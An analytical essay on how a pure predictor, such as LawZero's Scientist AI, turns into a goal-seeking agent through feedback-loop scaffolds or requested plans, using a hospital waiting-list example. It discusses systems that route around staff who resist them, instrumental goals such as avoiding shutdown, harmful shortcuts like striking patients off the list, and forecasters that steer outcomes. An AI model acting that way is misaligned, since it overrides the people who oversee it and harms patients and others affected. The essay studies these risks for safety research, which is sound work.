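# Making an agent out of a predictor through feedback loops or requested plans, and how the risks compare

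## Predictors, agents and the two ways from one to the other

A predictor is an AI system trained to give accurate probabilities or answers, but not trained on the effects of those answers. For example, a weather model's forecast is good if the weather matches it, regardless of what people did after reading it. An agent is a system whose outputs are selected, for example by training, a search or a few lines of code, because they bring about certain outcomes. Chess engines and programs that trade shares for profit are agents in this sense. Some AI safety researchers hope that a very capable predictor would be safer than a very capable agent, since a system that isn't trying to bring about any outcome has no reason to deceive or resist its users.

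The weak point of this hope is that people act on a predictor's answers. Users can repeatedly carry out what it recommends, tell it what happened, and ask again. They can also ask once for a complete plan and follow it. Either way, the predictor becomes part of something that pursues a goal, although nobody has changed the predictor itself.

### A hospital with a waiting list

Suppose 2,000 people are waiting for a hip replacement at a hospital, and the managers want fewer than 500 on the list by 1 July, six months away. They have a predictor that only takes in a statement and returns the probability that it is true. They type in "If we open two more operating theatres on Saturdays, fewer than 500 patients will be waiting on 1 July". The predictor returns 0.2, and the managers still make all the decisions. This number is usually written $Q(y \mid x)$, the probability of statement $y$ given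 the context $x$, which is whatever the managers have supplied about staff, beds and referrals.

How would one tell this system from an agent that happened to give the same answer? A commenter in *Superintelligent agents pose catastrophic risks*, a 2025 thread on the discussion forum LessWrong, offered a good test. An agent's outputs have to change with what people will do in response, because the agent needs its outcome to come about even if they try to prevent it. A predictor's outputs depend on a criterion such as truth, and stay the same whatever people do next. If the managers distrusted the machine and meant to do the opposite of whatever it favoured, an agent working for a short list would have to talk Saturday surgery down. The predictor would still return 0.2. (The commenter set aside self-fulfilling prophecies, where releasing a forecast changes the thing it forecasts.)

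The older name for an AI that only answers questions is an oracle, regardless of how the system was made. According to *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), past work on oracles tried to contain a fully formed superintelligence, which could answer questions while having goals of its own. A predictor is an oracle trained in a way meant to keep such goals from forming.

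Suppose the managers now automate their queries with a short program. Every Monday it lists ten possible changes to the operating schedule, queries the predictor about each and enters the most promising one in the booking system. On Friday it adds the new length of the waiting list to the context for the following week. This program is a scaffold, meaning ordinary code that queries a model, carries out its outputs and returns the results to it. Engineers now often call it a harness, which the glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines as the software that supplies the control loop, runs the tools and manages the turns. The cycle from output to action to observed effect and back to the model is a feedback loop. A manager who reads the answer and makes the change by hand also closes the loop, but more slowly.

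The alternative is a plan request, a question whose answer is a full sequence of steps towards a goal, given before anyone takes the first one. In January, the managers ask for the twenty-six weekly changes most likely to bring the list under 500, then work through them. A chatbot can write such a plan directly, but if a predictor only returns probabilities, a person or a second program has to propose plans for it to score. With ten possible changes a week there are $10^{26}$ plans, far too many to score one by one, whereas the Monday program needs only 260 questions for the half-year.

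The difference is easy to see in symbols. Write $G$ for "fewer than 500 patients on 1 July", $h_t$ for everything on record at the start of week $t$, and $\mathrm{do}(a)$ for actually making change $a$. The loop picks

$$a_t = \arg\max_a \, Q(G \mid h_t, \mathrm{do}(a)), \qquad h_{t+1} = (h_t, a_t, o_t),$$

where $o_t$ is what the hospital observed that week. The plan is

$$(a_1, \dots, a_{26}) = \arg\max \, Q(G \mid h_1, \mathrm{do}(a_1, \dots, a_{26})).$$

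The second expression contains no $o_t$, so the step for March is fixed whatever happens in February. The first expression is a policy, meaning a rule that gives an action for any record that might arise. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist whose proposal set off the LessWrong thread, made the same point in a 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. He said that anyone with an honest predictor can get a policy from it by asking how likely a given action is to achieve a given goal.

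Engineers who write about agents tend to settle the matter by definition. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, uses "agent" only for a system that keeps up a loop with its environment around some objective, as opposed to a single call to a model. By that definition, the Monday program makes an agent and the January plan never could. This is a sensible way to sort software, but the managers can't use it to judge which of the two is more likely to do something terrible to their patients, because a single answer can also come from a search for whatever brings about an outcome.

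### LawZero and Scientist AI

Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit organisation in Montréal, in June 2025 to develop a predictor he calls Scientist AI. Philanthropic backers provided the first $40 million, and in September 2026 LawZero (2026) announced a commitment of up to 300 million Canadian dollars from Canada and Germany. The central component takes in a statement and returns a probability, as the hospital's predictor does. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of rain in Montréal on 1 January 2030, with an output of 0.05. Two features of the training are meant to keep the predictor from acquiring goals. First, the developers rewrite most of the training text as records of who claimed what, so that the predictor has to explain human writing, including the human aims in it, and is not rewarded for imitating it. Second, the training is consequence-invariant, which means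 that the effects of releasing a prediction never influence which predictor the training selects. The predictor is surrounded by a scaffold with a guardrail, which withholds an output or action when its predicted risk of harm is too high. According to Bengio's launch statement, *Introducing LawZero*, the system is also meant to be memoryless, so that it carries nothing over from one query to the next.

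### Three components of agency

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), which set out the proposal, breaks agency into affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence, each a matter of degree. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a non-technical overview from LawZero, gives the fullest recent wording.

Affordances are the actions open to a system. A bathroom scale can only display a weight, a chess robot can move pieces on a board, and a language model with internet access can send emails and run code.

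Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system favours some outcomes over others and chooses accordingly. Fornasiere and colleagues describe this as breaking a symmetry, in which no outcome stands out as the one to aim at until the system prefers one, all else being equal. A chess engine prefers winning to losing. A classifier that learns only to match its observations has no such preference, but it gains one if its designers give one class double weight. A language model that has learned only the statistics of human text is not goal-directed as a predictor of that text, but a scaffold can easily make it so, because people write in pursuit of goals and a prompt that sets up a goal elicits goal-directed text.

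Intelligence covers learning, memory and the ability to reason from what one knows.

In 2025 Bengio and colleagues argued that the dangers they had in mind require all three components, so eliminating any one would deal with most of the risk of losing control. Fornasiere and colleagues now write that removing one "substantially reduces" the risks. This milder claim is easier to defend, because a user may be able to put back a component that the designers took out.

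That is what happens at the hospital. By itself, the predictor has plenty of intelligence but no goal, and its only affordance is to display a number. The Monday program adds affordances, because its choices go straight into the booking system. It also adds goal-directedness, because a line of code that picks the highest probability builds in a preference for a short list over a long one, and that preference applies every week, whatever the circumstances. According to the 2025 paper, a goal needs some persistent state so that the system can keep track of what it is pursuing, which is one reason for building Scientist AI without memory. The scaffold supplies that memory from outside, as a growing record. It also adds a little to intelligence in the broad sense above, because the system as a whole has more information in May than it did in January, even though the predictor's internal settings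 don't change.

The January plan adds less, or at least less that one can see. The goal is in the question, and picking the best of many candidate plans breaks the same symmetry as the Monday program, but only once. Only a document persists afterwards. Its affordances are those of whoever follows it, which may be slight if a cautious committee debates each step and very large if a program executes the whole list unread. The plan adds nothing to what the system knows. If two anaesthetists resign in the third week, the plan will still include them until somebody reports the resignations and asks for a new one, and doing that every week creates a feedback loop.

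A plan can also involve more agency than the user asked for. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critical post on LessWrong, gives the example of a user who asks how to cure cancer. The answer would be a sequence of steps, and one of them could be to build an AI agent that works on cancer.

### The recipe in the 2025 paper

Bengio and colleagues explain in their 2025 paper how their system, the Scientist AI, could be turned into an agent. A user would ask it what to do to achieve some goal and keep giving it the observations that follow from each of its actions. They raise this as a problem of misuse, since somebody might want an agent without guardrails for military or economic purposes, and they give building a dangerous new weapon as an example of a goal. They add that a user could also create an agent inadvertently, by writing a program that repeatedly asks the system what an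 agent would do and then executes the answers. They propose guardrails, security around access to the system, and laws to address both risks.

The recipe combines both routes. Asking what one should do to achieve a goal is requesting a plan, at least when the answer has more than one step, and the stream of observations is a feedback loop. The distinction between the routes hardly matters for a warning about misuse, since a determined user will use both, but it matters a lot to anyone deciding what to permit. A hospital could allow plans and forbid automatic execution, or allow small automatic adjustments and forbid six-month strategies, and it would need to know which rule is safer.

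Elsewhere, the same paper discusses each ingredient separately. It warns that requesting action plans could bring back the risk of instrumental goals (subgoals such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown, which help with almost any aim), even though no reward is involved. It also says that feeding the system's outputs and new observations into the next query is how one would turn it into an agent, which is why the design avoids doing so. The LessWrong commenter distinguished the two more sharply, describing the scaffolded loop and the plan as separate ways to extract agency from an oracle, and judged the plan much less worrying.

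### Why the question matters in 2026

The leading AI assistants are not predictors in this sense. Their developers first train them to imitate human writing and then, according to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), reward the answers that users approve of. This second stage is reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever outputs led to high reward. Developers also use it to train models to act. TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* (2025) describes a model attempting mathematics or coding problems with checkable answers and receiving a reward for the series of actions that reaches a solution. Companies then sell the result as an agent, with a scaffold already around it. If such a system does harm in pursuit of a goal, it is hard to tell how much of the goal-seeking came from the loop, how much came from the request,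 and how much was already in the model.

A pure predictor would allow a clean comparison of the risks, but it is still an ideal and a research programme. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*, and they will first serve as guardrails on other companies' agents.

Even so, LawZero intends to go further. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the world is demanding agents, and that the step after the guardrail is an agentic Scientist AI that reuses the predictor, with modified training, to choose actions as well. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, recalled critics objecting that an oracle would be too easy to convert into an agent, because someone could simply ask it which action would succeed. Bengio agreed that the new plan does something similar but argued that the safety properties can survive it. So far, Bengio and colleagues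 have proved a safety theorem for the predictor behind the guardrail, under stated assumptions, and they say it does not cover agentic scaffolds built on top of that predictor. Conversion was once discussed as a form of misuse but is now a design task, and the designers will have to choose how much of each route to use.

A fair comparison of the feedback loop and the plan request gives both the same predictor, the same goal and the same access to the hospital. Comparing a loop that fully controls the booking system with a plan that a committee reads aloud would mostly measure the difference in access. A system is dangerous in the sense used here if it shortens the waiting list by means nobody would have approved, such as striking off every patient who misses one telephone call, and finds another way to the same end when the staff stop it. A schedule that only fails to shorten the list is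 not dangerous in this sense. The question is which of the two methods gives rise to more dangerous goal-seeking under these equal conditions.

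## Does agency lie in the model, in its training or in its use?

The hospital's Monday program and its January plan use the same predictor. If agency depends only on the model's training, neither the loop nor the plan request can add any. If it depends only on whether people act on the answers, both methods make an agent. In either case, there is nothing to compare. Commenters in *Superintelligent agents pose catastrophic risks* disagreed about what agency depends on, taking four positions.

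### Four positions

The bluntest position was that a system is an agent as soon as anyone acts on its advice, even by running an experiment it suggested. The best argument for this came from a critic in the thread, who objected to the sharp line that the 2025 paper on Scientist AI draws between a chess engine and a classifier. The critic pointed out that one could easily train a program that only classifies chess moves by quality. Anyone who plays its top-rated move then has a chess player, although the only change is that people now call the output a "move" instead of a "classification". Language models can likewise always be described as merely predicting the next word. Almost any system can be described as something other than an agent, but such a description is little help in predicting what will happen once the system's outputs reach the world. A later commenter added that any consistent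 causal path from an oracle's answers to the world might create some kind of agent by accident, even without feedback.

Another commenter thought that only training determines whether a system is an agent. On this view, agency depends on what the system is trying to do, and people's later use of its outputs can't change that. The view is natural because people act on plenty of things that are not agents. The hospital's managers might cancel a clinic because of a figure in a spreadsheet, but nobody would call the spreadsheet an agent.

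The reply was that training is only one of several places where developers create an agent. Scaffolding is another, and a sufficiently elaborate prompt might be too. The commenter conceded that scaffolds produced only poor agents in early 2025, though they have become much better since. The best argument for this view is that nobody knows how far one can infer a scaffolded system's behaviour from the bare model. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) examines the assumption that one can, and points out that the inputs, outputs, interactions and internal processing all differ between the two. It describes its evidence against the assumption as preliminary and the question as open. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* names the kind of agency each side has in mind. Explicit agency comes from a visible loop that keeps prompting the model to act until the task is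 done, while implicit agency consists of drives that the model picked up in training without anyone designing them.

The remaining position was that the model and its use may together be an agent although neither is one alone. The commenter who suggested this compared it to John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a person who understands no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. A standard reply is that the whole room understands Chinese even if the person in it doesn't. The commenter excluded the trivial case in which the user is already an agent and the model is a tool. The Monday program is a good example of the nontrivial case. Neither a line of code that picks the largest of ten numbers nor a device that returns probabilities is an agent by any ordinary standard, but together they pursue a short waiting list.

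Engineers have moved towards this last view. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) takes the thing to be judged as a configured system

$$S = (M, H, E, U),$$

where $M$ is the model, $H$ the harness, $E$ the environment it operates in and $U$ the user or institution that delegates authority to it. Changing the available commands, or the form in which feedback arrives, can change the results while the model stays the same. The survey deliberately leaves the people affected out of $U$. At the hospital those are the patients, who live with the consequences but never delegated anything.

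### The listener test

The commenter mattmacdermott proposed the test with the distrustful managers, described earlier, in reply to the claim that acting on an oracle's answers makes it as much of an agent as any other system. Only an agent has to fit its outputs to what the listener will do, so that it gets its outcome even if the listener resists. If two listeners respond differently to an oracle, the same answer leads to two different outcomes.

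To turn this into a test, let $r$ be the listener's rule for responding to an output $y$, and let $G$ be the outcome that the system might be aiming at. Keep the question fixed, change $r$, give the system the information that $r$ has changed, and see what it returns. A system that aims at $G$ returns

$$y^*(r) = \arg\max_y P(G \mid r(y)),$$

which depends on $r$. An oracle returns the true answer, whatever $r$ is.

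The question needs care, because "Will fewer than 500 patients be waiting on 1 July?" is partly about what the staff will do. An honest answer therefore changes when the staff change their minds. An agent changes its answer to whichever one keeps the outcome in place.

A route planner is the easiest case. If a driver asks for the fastest way to the airport but has decided to take the opposite turning at every junction, the planner still returns the usual route, and the driver misses the flight. A system designed to get the driver to the airport would deliberately give the wrong directions, so that the driver took the right turnings. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* observes that a tool like the route planner won't optimise traffic flows or run a self-driving car to the destination. A service that did manage traffic flows would have to adjust its advice to how many drivers followed it.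 If half of them ignored its diversions, it would have to tell more drivers to divert to keep the motorway clear.

The chess classifier on its own also counts as an oracle, because its marks stay the same even if its user decides to play the worst-marked move every time. This changes if we add a rule that always plays the top-marked move and treat the opponent as the one who resists. Each reply by the opponent changes the position and therefore the marks, so the next move counters the reply. Together, the classifier and the rule overcome someone who is trying hard to prevent a win, which meets the criterion. The critic was right that nothing inside the program has to change, but wrong that only a label does, because someone has to add a rule for choosing moves. The goal was already in the marks, since a "good" move in chess means one that helps to win.

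The predictor in a loop works in the same way. Suppose a booking clerk who objects to Saturday work starts cancelling the extra operating sessions. Suppose also that, once the cancellations are on record, the predictor's figure for opening Saturday theatres falls from 0.20 to 0.05, which makes sending patients to a neighbouring hospital the best option at 0.15. Both figures are plain forecasts that the predictor would return to anybody. The Monday program nevertheless switches to the neighbouring hospital and so works around the clerk's cancellations. The predictor, which is an oracle by itself, behaves like an agent when the program is attached.

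A requested plan can overcome only resistance that was foreseeable at the time of the request. If the record already shows in January that this clerk cancels Saturday sessions, the January plan with the highest probability of success will probably avoid relying on them. If the clerk starts only in March, the plan will still list Saturday sessions that never take place.

Another commenter in the thread raised a harder case. People will want to use an oracle in obvious ways, such as asking it what code to put into a robot and then installing that code. It seems clear that even an oracle trained only for truth could exert optimisation pressure on the world when used like this. The true answer to "Which program would keep this corridor clearest?" is a program extremely good at keeping the corridor clear, perhaps by locking the ward doors. The oracle would not distort its answer to get the program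 installed, so it passes the listener test, but the installed program might well fail it. The test is good at detecting whether the source of an answer is pursuing something, but an honest answer about how to achieve a goal can still be dangerous to follow.

### A causal definition of agents

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) had already offered a similar formal definition. (Co-author Matt MacDermott's name matches the username in the thread.) Roughly, an agent is a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. A rock of the right size can block a pipe very effectively, but it isn't an agent by this definition because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. A firm is an agent because it would change its price if it found that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

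In the worked example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it reaches the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore finds the cheese with probability $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$, and going left with probability 0.30. If the experimenters change the ice so that the mouse slips three times out of four, these two probabilities swap, and over many trials the mouse learns to go left. To test whether the mouse values the right-hand square for its own sake, the experimenters make the chance of finding cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, and then change the ice again. If the mouse no longer adapts, its position mattered to it only as a means of getting cheese.

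The listener test is a special case of this. The listener, like the ice, comes between the output and the outcome. A listener who does the opposite of each recommendation is like ice that nearly always sends the mouse the wrong way.

Under this definition, a thermostat is not an agent, but the thermostat together with the process that created it is. If somebody rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would carry on as before, but its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change. Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning in the same way. The training process is an agent because training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, but the finished policy is generally not an agent because it no longer changes. This gives some support to the view that training determines agency, though it places the agency in the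 training process and not in the resulting model. This reasoning also seems to rule out modern language models too easily. Their internal settings are fixed after training too, but a model that reads in its prompt that the heater now cools can change its output accordingly.

Their analysis of actor-critic systems, a common design in reinforcement learning, is more useful for the hospital. The critic estimates the reward that each possible action would bring, and the actor simply takes the action with the highest estimate. The critic is trained only for accuracy, by maximising $-(R-Y)^2$, where $Y$ is its estimate for the action taken and $R$ is the reward that follows. Kenton and colleagues show that if the diagram has the critic as the only agent, the standard analysis implies that the system isn't trying to influence its surroundings or its reward. They call this incorrect, since in any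 practical sense the system is trying to influence both. Drawing the critic and the actor as two separate agents, or merging them into one, avoids the mistake.

The Monday program is an actor and the predictor is its critic, except that nobody trains the predictor on what the hospital does next. Inspecting them separately could easily miss what they do together. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), which builds on the same causal definition, separates agency into generating actions, having a model of how actions lead to outcomes, and adapting. A thermostat generates actions but has no outcome model, because its designers worked out in advance what its actions would do. At the hospital, the predictor supplies the outcome model, the program generates the actions, and the weekly record lets the combined system adapt. The January plan has the outcome model and the actions, but it can't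 adapt.

A weakness of the causal definition is that its verdict depends on which variables the diagram includes. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that leaving one out can make a means look like a goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that their method finds an agent in one version of the mouse example and none in another, although the two are essentially the same causal model. It proposes a continuous measure of goal-directedness instead of a yes-or-no verdict. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, go further and argue that every judgement about agency depends on a frame of reference. One has to decide where the system's boundary lies, what counts as the source of an action, which goals are meaningful and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be described as having that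 temperature as its goal.

Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame and regard the choice as arbitrary in principle, though it needn't be in practice. A hospital that wants to know what will happen to its patients should draw the boundary around everything that runs without further human decisions, because it will have to stop all of that if things go wrong. A company deciding whether to release the predictor has to draw the boundary around the predictor alone, because it can't know what programs its customers will write. Much of the disagreement in the thread looks like one between people with these two jobs.

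### When a forecast changes what it forecasts

In a footnote, mattmacdermott set aside self-fulfilling predictions. They are a problem for the listener test because the true answer may depend on how the listener uses it.

Suppose a forecaster publishes the probability $p$ that customers will start a run on a bank, all trying to withdraw their money at once. If the forecast is below 0.5, people stay calm and the probability of a run is 0.05. Otherwise they panic and it is 0.95:

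$$f(p) = \begin{cases} 0.05 & \text{if } p < 0.5, \\ 0.95 & \text{if } p \geq 0.5. \end{cases}$$

A published forecast $p$ is accurate only if $f(p) = p$, where $f(p)$ is the probability of the event once $p$ is published. A forecast of 0.3 is wrong, because publishing it makes the probability 0.05. But 0.05 and 0.95 are both accurate, and knowing more about the bank would not favour either, so whatever chooses between them also determines whether the bank is likely to survive. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, gives a similar example in which a founder asks how likely a startup is to succeed and the investors read the answer too. In that example, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each be accurate if announced. Heitzig concludes that choosing among such answers is an act, and that a capable system could learn to use any discretion over the choice.

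Suppose a forecaster's training rewards a low squared error between its published forecasts and what then happens. An accurate forecast of $p$ has an expected squared error of $p(1-p)$, which is 0.0475 for both 0.05 and 0.95, so the score doesn't favour either. But if a high forecast led to a run with probability 0.99, the expected error of announcing the run would fall to 0.0099, and training would favour the forecaster that ruins the bank. If a low forecast instead reduced the probability of a run to 0.001, training would favour announcing calm. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) warns of this incentive to bring about outcomes with less uncertainty, even when the forecasts themselves are approximately accurate. Such a forecaster would count as an agent by the causal definition, and its goal would be a predictable outcome, whether or not that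 ruined the bank.

Consequence-invariant training is meant to remove this incentive, because the outcomes of published forecasts are never used in training. It is less certain that this also produces a predictor that takes no account of its own influence. According to *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, an oracle that ignores the effects of its predictions would be ideal for safety but is unlikely to arise by default, and nobody currently knows how to structure training to make it more likely.

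One remedy is to ask a counterfactual question that has a single answer, such as "How likely is a bank run if nobody ever reads this forecast?" Heitzig objects that the premise is false as soon as anyone reads the answer. If customers are already nervous and the probability without a forecast is 0.6, publishing 0.6 raises it to 0.95, so the forecast no longer matches the actual probability. This matters a great deal to a central bank, though it might not matter for a guardrail.

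Heitzig's own remedy is to have the oracle report a range, fixed by a rule that leaves it no choice. In the simplest version, the oracle starts from the probability without any forecast, works out what probability would result from announcing it, and repeats this with each new number until the number settles. It then reports the range from the first number to the last. For example, a run on the bank might have a probability of 0.1 without any forecast. If announcing 0.1 would lower the probability to 0.05, and announcing 0.05 would leave it there, the oracle reports "0.05 to 0.1". This assumes that people never react more strongly to a range than to the numbers in it. A more even-handed version of the rule has to include every self-consistent value, and it would report "0.05 to 0.95".

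The choice between these versions seems to be a real modelling decision, as Heitzig calls it, because it can change what customers do. They will probably leave their money where it is if they read "5 to 10 per cent", but may not if they read "5 to 95 per cent". The rule moves the decision from the oracle to whoever writes the rule, which is an improvement because one can ask that person for reasons.

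Bengio and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a different way. Their predictor treats a published forecast as something imposed from outside, so it can answer "How likely is a run if we publish 0.05?" and "How likely is a run if we publish 0.95?" separately, and each question has one answer. As Heitzig points out, the choice between the two forecasts then falls to the scaffold. Bengio and colleagues want the scaffold to make such choices by written criteria that outsiders can audit, and one criterion they suggest is a lower predicted probability of harm. At the bank, that means publishing 0.05. The scaffold would then be steering the outcome, openly and for a good reason, while the predictor only supplied the probabilities.

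### How far training pushes towards agency

The commenter mattmacdermott accepted that a scaffold can turn an oracle into an agent, but still thought that training greatly affects the chance of ending up with a dangerous agent. The commenter proposed a spectrum on which the risk rises with four factors: how much the training signal depends on outcomes, how long a period developers measure those outcomes over, how tightly a feedback loop couples the system to its surroundings, and how much of the world an output must act through to produce the outcome.

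The system at the top of the spectrum is trained on a company's stock price, and takes many actions and receives many observations every second for years. Its reward depends on how customers, competitors and regulators respond to its outputs, so it can only do well by learning to handle them. Reinforcement learning for language models in early 2025 was much lower on the spectrum. It rewarded outcomes, but over shorter episodes and with a looser connection to the outside world. Systems at the bottom have training that judges their outputs directly and ignores what those outputs cause. A competent system from the top is almost bound to be a powerful agent, while one from the bottom is much less likely to be, because its training has not selected for behaviour that is effective at causing things.

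One exception, which mattmacdermott acknowledged, is that a model trained to imitate the outputs of the stock-price system could become a copy of the agent, even with no outcomes in its training signal. The commenter considered such cases unrepresentative. The commenter also admitted that an agent might arise by accident at the bottom of the spectrum, but thought it would be strange if an agent were about equally likely all the way along. That seems right, and the critic who had started the discussion agreed that the proposals push away from agency.

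A different commenter raised a possible drawback of moving down. Agency is useful, so a system trained near the bottom might need much more computing power to become equally good at, say, finding a cure for cancer, and more computing power might bring more agency with it. For example, the commenter imagined developers who give up normal training and draw a network's settings at random until the network happens to score well, which hardly anyone would think safer. Nobody in the thread could say which effect is larger, and the commenter suspected that finding out would take experiments.

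The critic's main reply was that any system trained to predict what agents do over long periods will come to understand how agents could achieve their goals, wherever it sits on the spectrum. The critic compared this to decision transformers, which are trained only to predict the next action in records of past behaviour, given the score that the whole episode eventually achieved. When a user later enters a high score, the model returns the sort of action that usually precedes high scores. The critic also thought that this knowledge might easily "jump the gap", so that a model trained to predict deceptive agents might come to use deception itself.

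Bengio and colleagues accept the first part of this. They want their predictor to model other agents' planning and deception, since it could hardly warn anyone about them otherwise, and they distinguish predicting an agent honestly from making predictions in order to influence what happens. The distinction is sound, but the decision transformer shows how easily a user can use a model's predictions to influence what happens. The user needs only a target and a rule for choosing to start using what the model knows about pursuing aims. A low place on the spectrum makes it less likely that a model has aims of its own, but it doesn't limit how much a user can get out of that knowledge.

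## How a feedback loop turns predictions into goal-seeking

The Monday program at the hospital needs very little code beyond the predictor itself:

```
goal   = "fewer than 500 patients waiting on 1 July"
record = everything the hospital knows in January

every Monday until 1 July:
    action      = choose(goal, record)
    observation = carry_out(action)
    record      = record + action + observation
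```

Only `choose` uses the predictor. The other lines are bookkeeping, and commercial agents have similar ones. *Seer* (Zhou, Zhou et al., 2026) uses the same cycle to describe an agent that researches questions on the web. *Agentic Large Language Models, a Survey* (Plaat, van Duijn et al., 2025) calls a model on its own passive because it gives output only in response to input. A loop keeps supplying input, so this passivity no longer limits what the system does.

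A programmer can write `choose` in two ways. With imitation, the program gets a prediction of what somebody else would do and then does that. With forecast-and-choose, it gets a forecast for each possible action and takes the action with the best forecast. The method affects how well the loop works and how dangerous it is.

### Imitation

The simplest query is "What would a capable hospital manager do next?" Here the goal-seeking comes from the imitated manager. The predictor doesn't need to prefer a short waiting list itself, as long as it accurately predicts a manager who does. Real managers also want to keep their patients alive and stay out of court, and a good imitation includes these aims as well as managers' vices. However, the program's own earlier choices enter the record as if the manager had made them, which can mislead the predictor about whom it is imitating.

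A variant leaves out the manager and asks which action tends to come before success. Decision transformers work like this. In symbols the query is $P(a \mid h, G)$, the probability of action $a$ given the history $h$ and the fact that the goal $G$ was eventually reached. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(a \mid h, G) = \frac{P(a \mid h)\; P(G \mid h, a)}{P(G \mid h)}.$$

The first factor on top is how often people take the action, and the second is how often it works. Suppose the hospital's records cover three kinds of decision:

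| Action | Share of past decisions | Chance of reaching the target | Share among successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evening clinics | 60% | 0.10 | 42% |
| Saturday theatres | 39% | 0.20 | 55% |
| Striking off patients who miss one call | 1% | 0.50 | 3% |

A program that draws its actions from the last column reaches the target 17% of the time, compared with 14% for the managers it learned from. A program that always takes the action most likely to reach the target strikes patients off, and succeeds 50% of the time. The first program does worse on the target because imitating the managers preserves some of their reluctance to strike patients off. This protection fades if each round's successes become the record that the next round imitates. With these numbers, striking patients off would make up about 70% of decisions by the fifth round.

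*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves a general version of this. To a first approximation, imitating successes improves the success rate as much as possible within a limit on how far the choices may move from the old ones. The limit heavily penalises actions that used to be rare. Exact imitation never lowers the success rate, but it may barely raise it. In the paper's example, a gambler chooses at random between two slot machines that pay out with probability 0.495 and 0.505. Imitating the winning plays raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005, while always playing the better machine would give 0.505.

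Copying the actions that led to past successes can fail because those successes came partly from luck. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) describes a simple gambling game in which decision transformers fail even with infinite data. This doesn't contradict Russo's guarantee, which applies to a fixed yes-or-no definition of success. Decision transformers let the user request any score, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that requesting a high one favours actions with the best lucky outcomes over those with the best average outcome.

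For example, suppose opening operating theatres on Saturdays reliably takes 300 patients off the waiting list. A new contractor takes off 1,000 one time in ten, but otherwise muddles the bookings and adds 200, for an average increase of 80. Every past drop of 1,000 involved the contractor, so if the managers ask the model what usually precedes such a drop, the accurate answer is hiring the contractor. Asking for a drop of 3,000 would be worse still, because no record contains one and nothing in the training determines what the model returns.

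### Forecast-and-choose

The Monday program uses forecast-and-choose when it takes the candidate with the highest $Q(G \mid h, \mathrm{do}(a))$. The notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$ means that somebody sets the action from outside, regardless of what would normally have led to it. Suppose managers used to open Saturday theatres mainly when the list was already out of control. Saturday surgery then tends to come before missed targets in the records, so merely learning that a hospital operates on Saturdays should lower one's estimate of its chances of meeting the target. Opening the theatres may still improve those chances. Because the program is choosing whether to open them, it needs the forecast for setting that action from outside.

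Here the goal-seeking is in the line of code that picks the highest number, and auditors can read that line, as Bengio and colleagues intend. That is an advantage over a goal hidden in a neural network. But auditors would learn only which number the program maximises. To find out that it will strike patients off, they would also have to look at the candidates and their forecasts.

Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, distinguishes predicting which action comes next, which is imitation, from predicting how the world responds to an action. One network can do both, but accuracy at the first doesn't guarantee accuracy at the second. Suwandi also warns that a program searching for the action with the best forecast will tend to choose one about which its predictor is too optimistic.

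Designers also have to decide how far ahead the system should look. The agent in *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (2025) learns games by having a language model describe the next state and immediate reward for each possible move. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, notes that such shallow lookahead takes little computation but is short-sighted, while a deep search takes exponentially more. With ten possible changes a week, looking one week ahead takes ten forecasts, and looking three weeks ahead means comparing 1,000 sequences.

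*Seer* gives a good idea of how much forecast-and-choose can add. A small language model proposes several next actions, such as web searches. A simulator, fitted to past searches and their results, predicts what each would return, and a third model scores how promising the resulting history looks. The scaffold searches through these imagined histories, carries out only the action it chooses, and records only the real response. On GAIA, a benchmark of practical questions that need web searches and other tools, this raised Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy from 13.6% to 41.7% without changing the model. The lower score also came from a loop, but that loop carried out whatever the model proposed. Some of the gain must come from the scoring model, though, which was trained on research runs labelled by whether they ended in the right answer.

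A feedback loop can produce goal-seeking without lookahead. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) study an idealised program that predicts the total future reward after each possible action, takes the action with the highest prediction, records what happens and repeats, occasionally picking an action at random instead. It never simulates the world or compares sequences of actions. Kim and Lee prove that, with suitable settings, its performance eventually gets arbitrarily close to the best possible. The main condition is that one of the predictor's initial hypotheses is correct, including about the program's own later behaviour. The hospital forecasts also depend on later behaviour, since a forecast made in January for 1 July depends on what the program will do in May. In the limit, accurate forecasts and a rule for taking the action with the highest one are therefore enough to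 make an excellent agent without planning.

### AIXI

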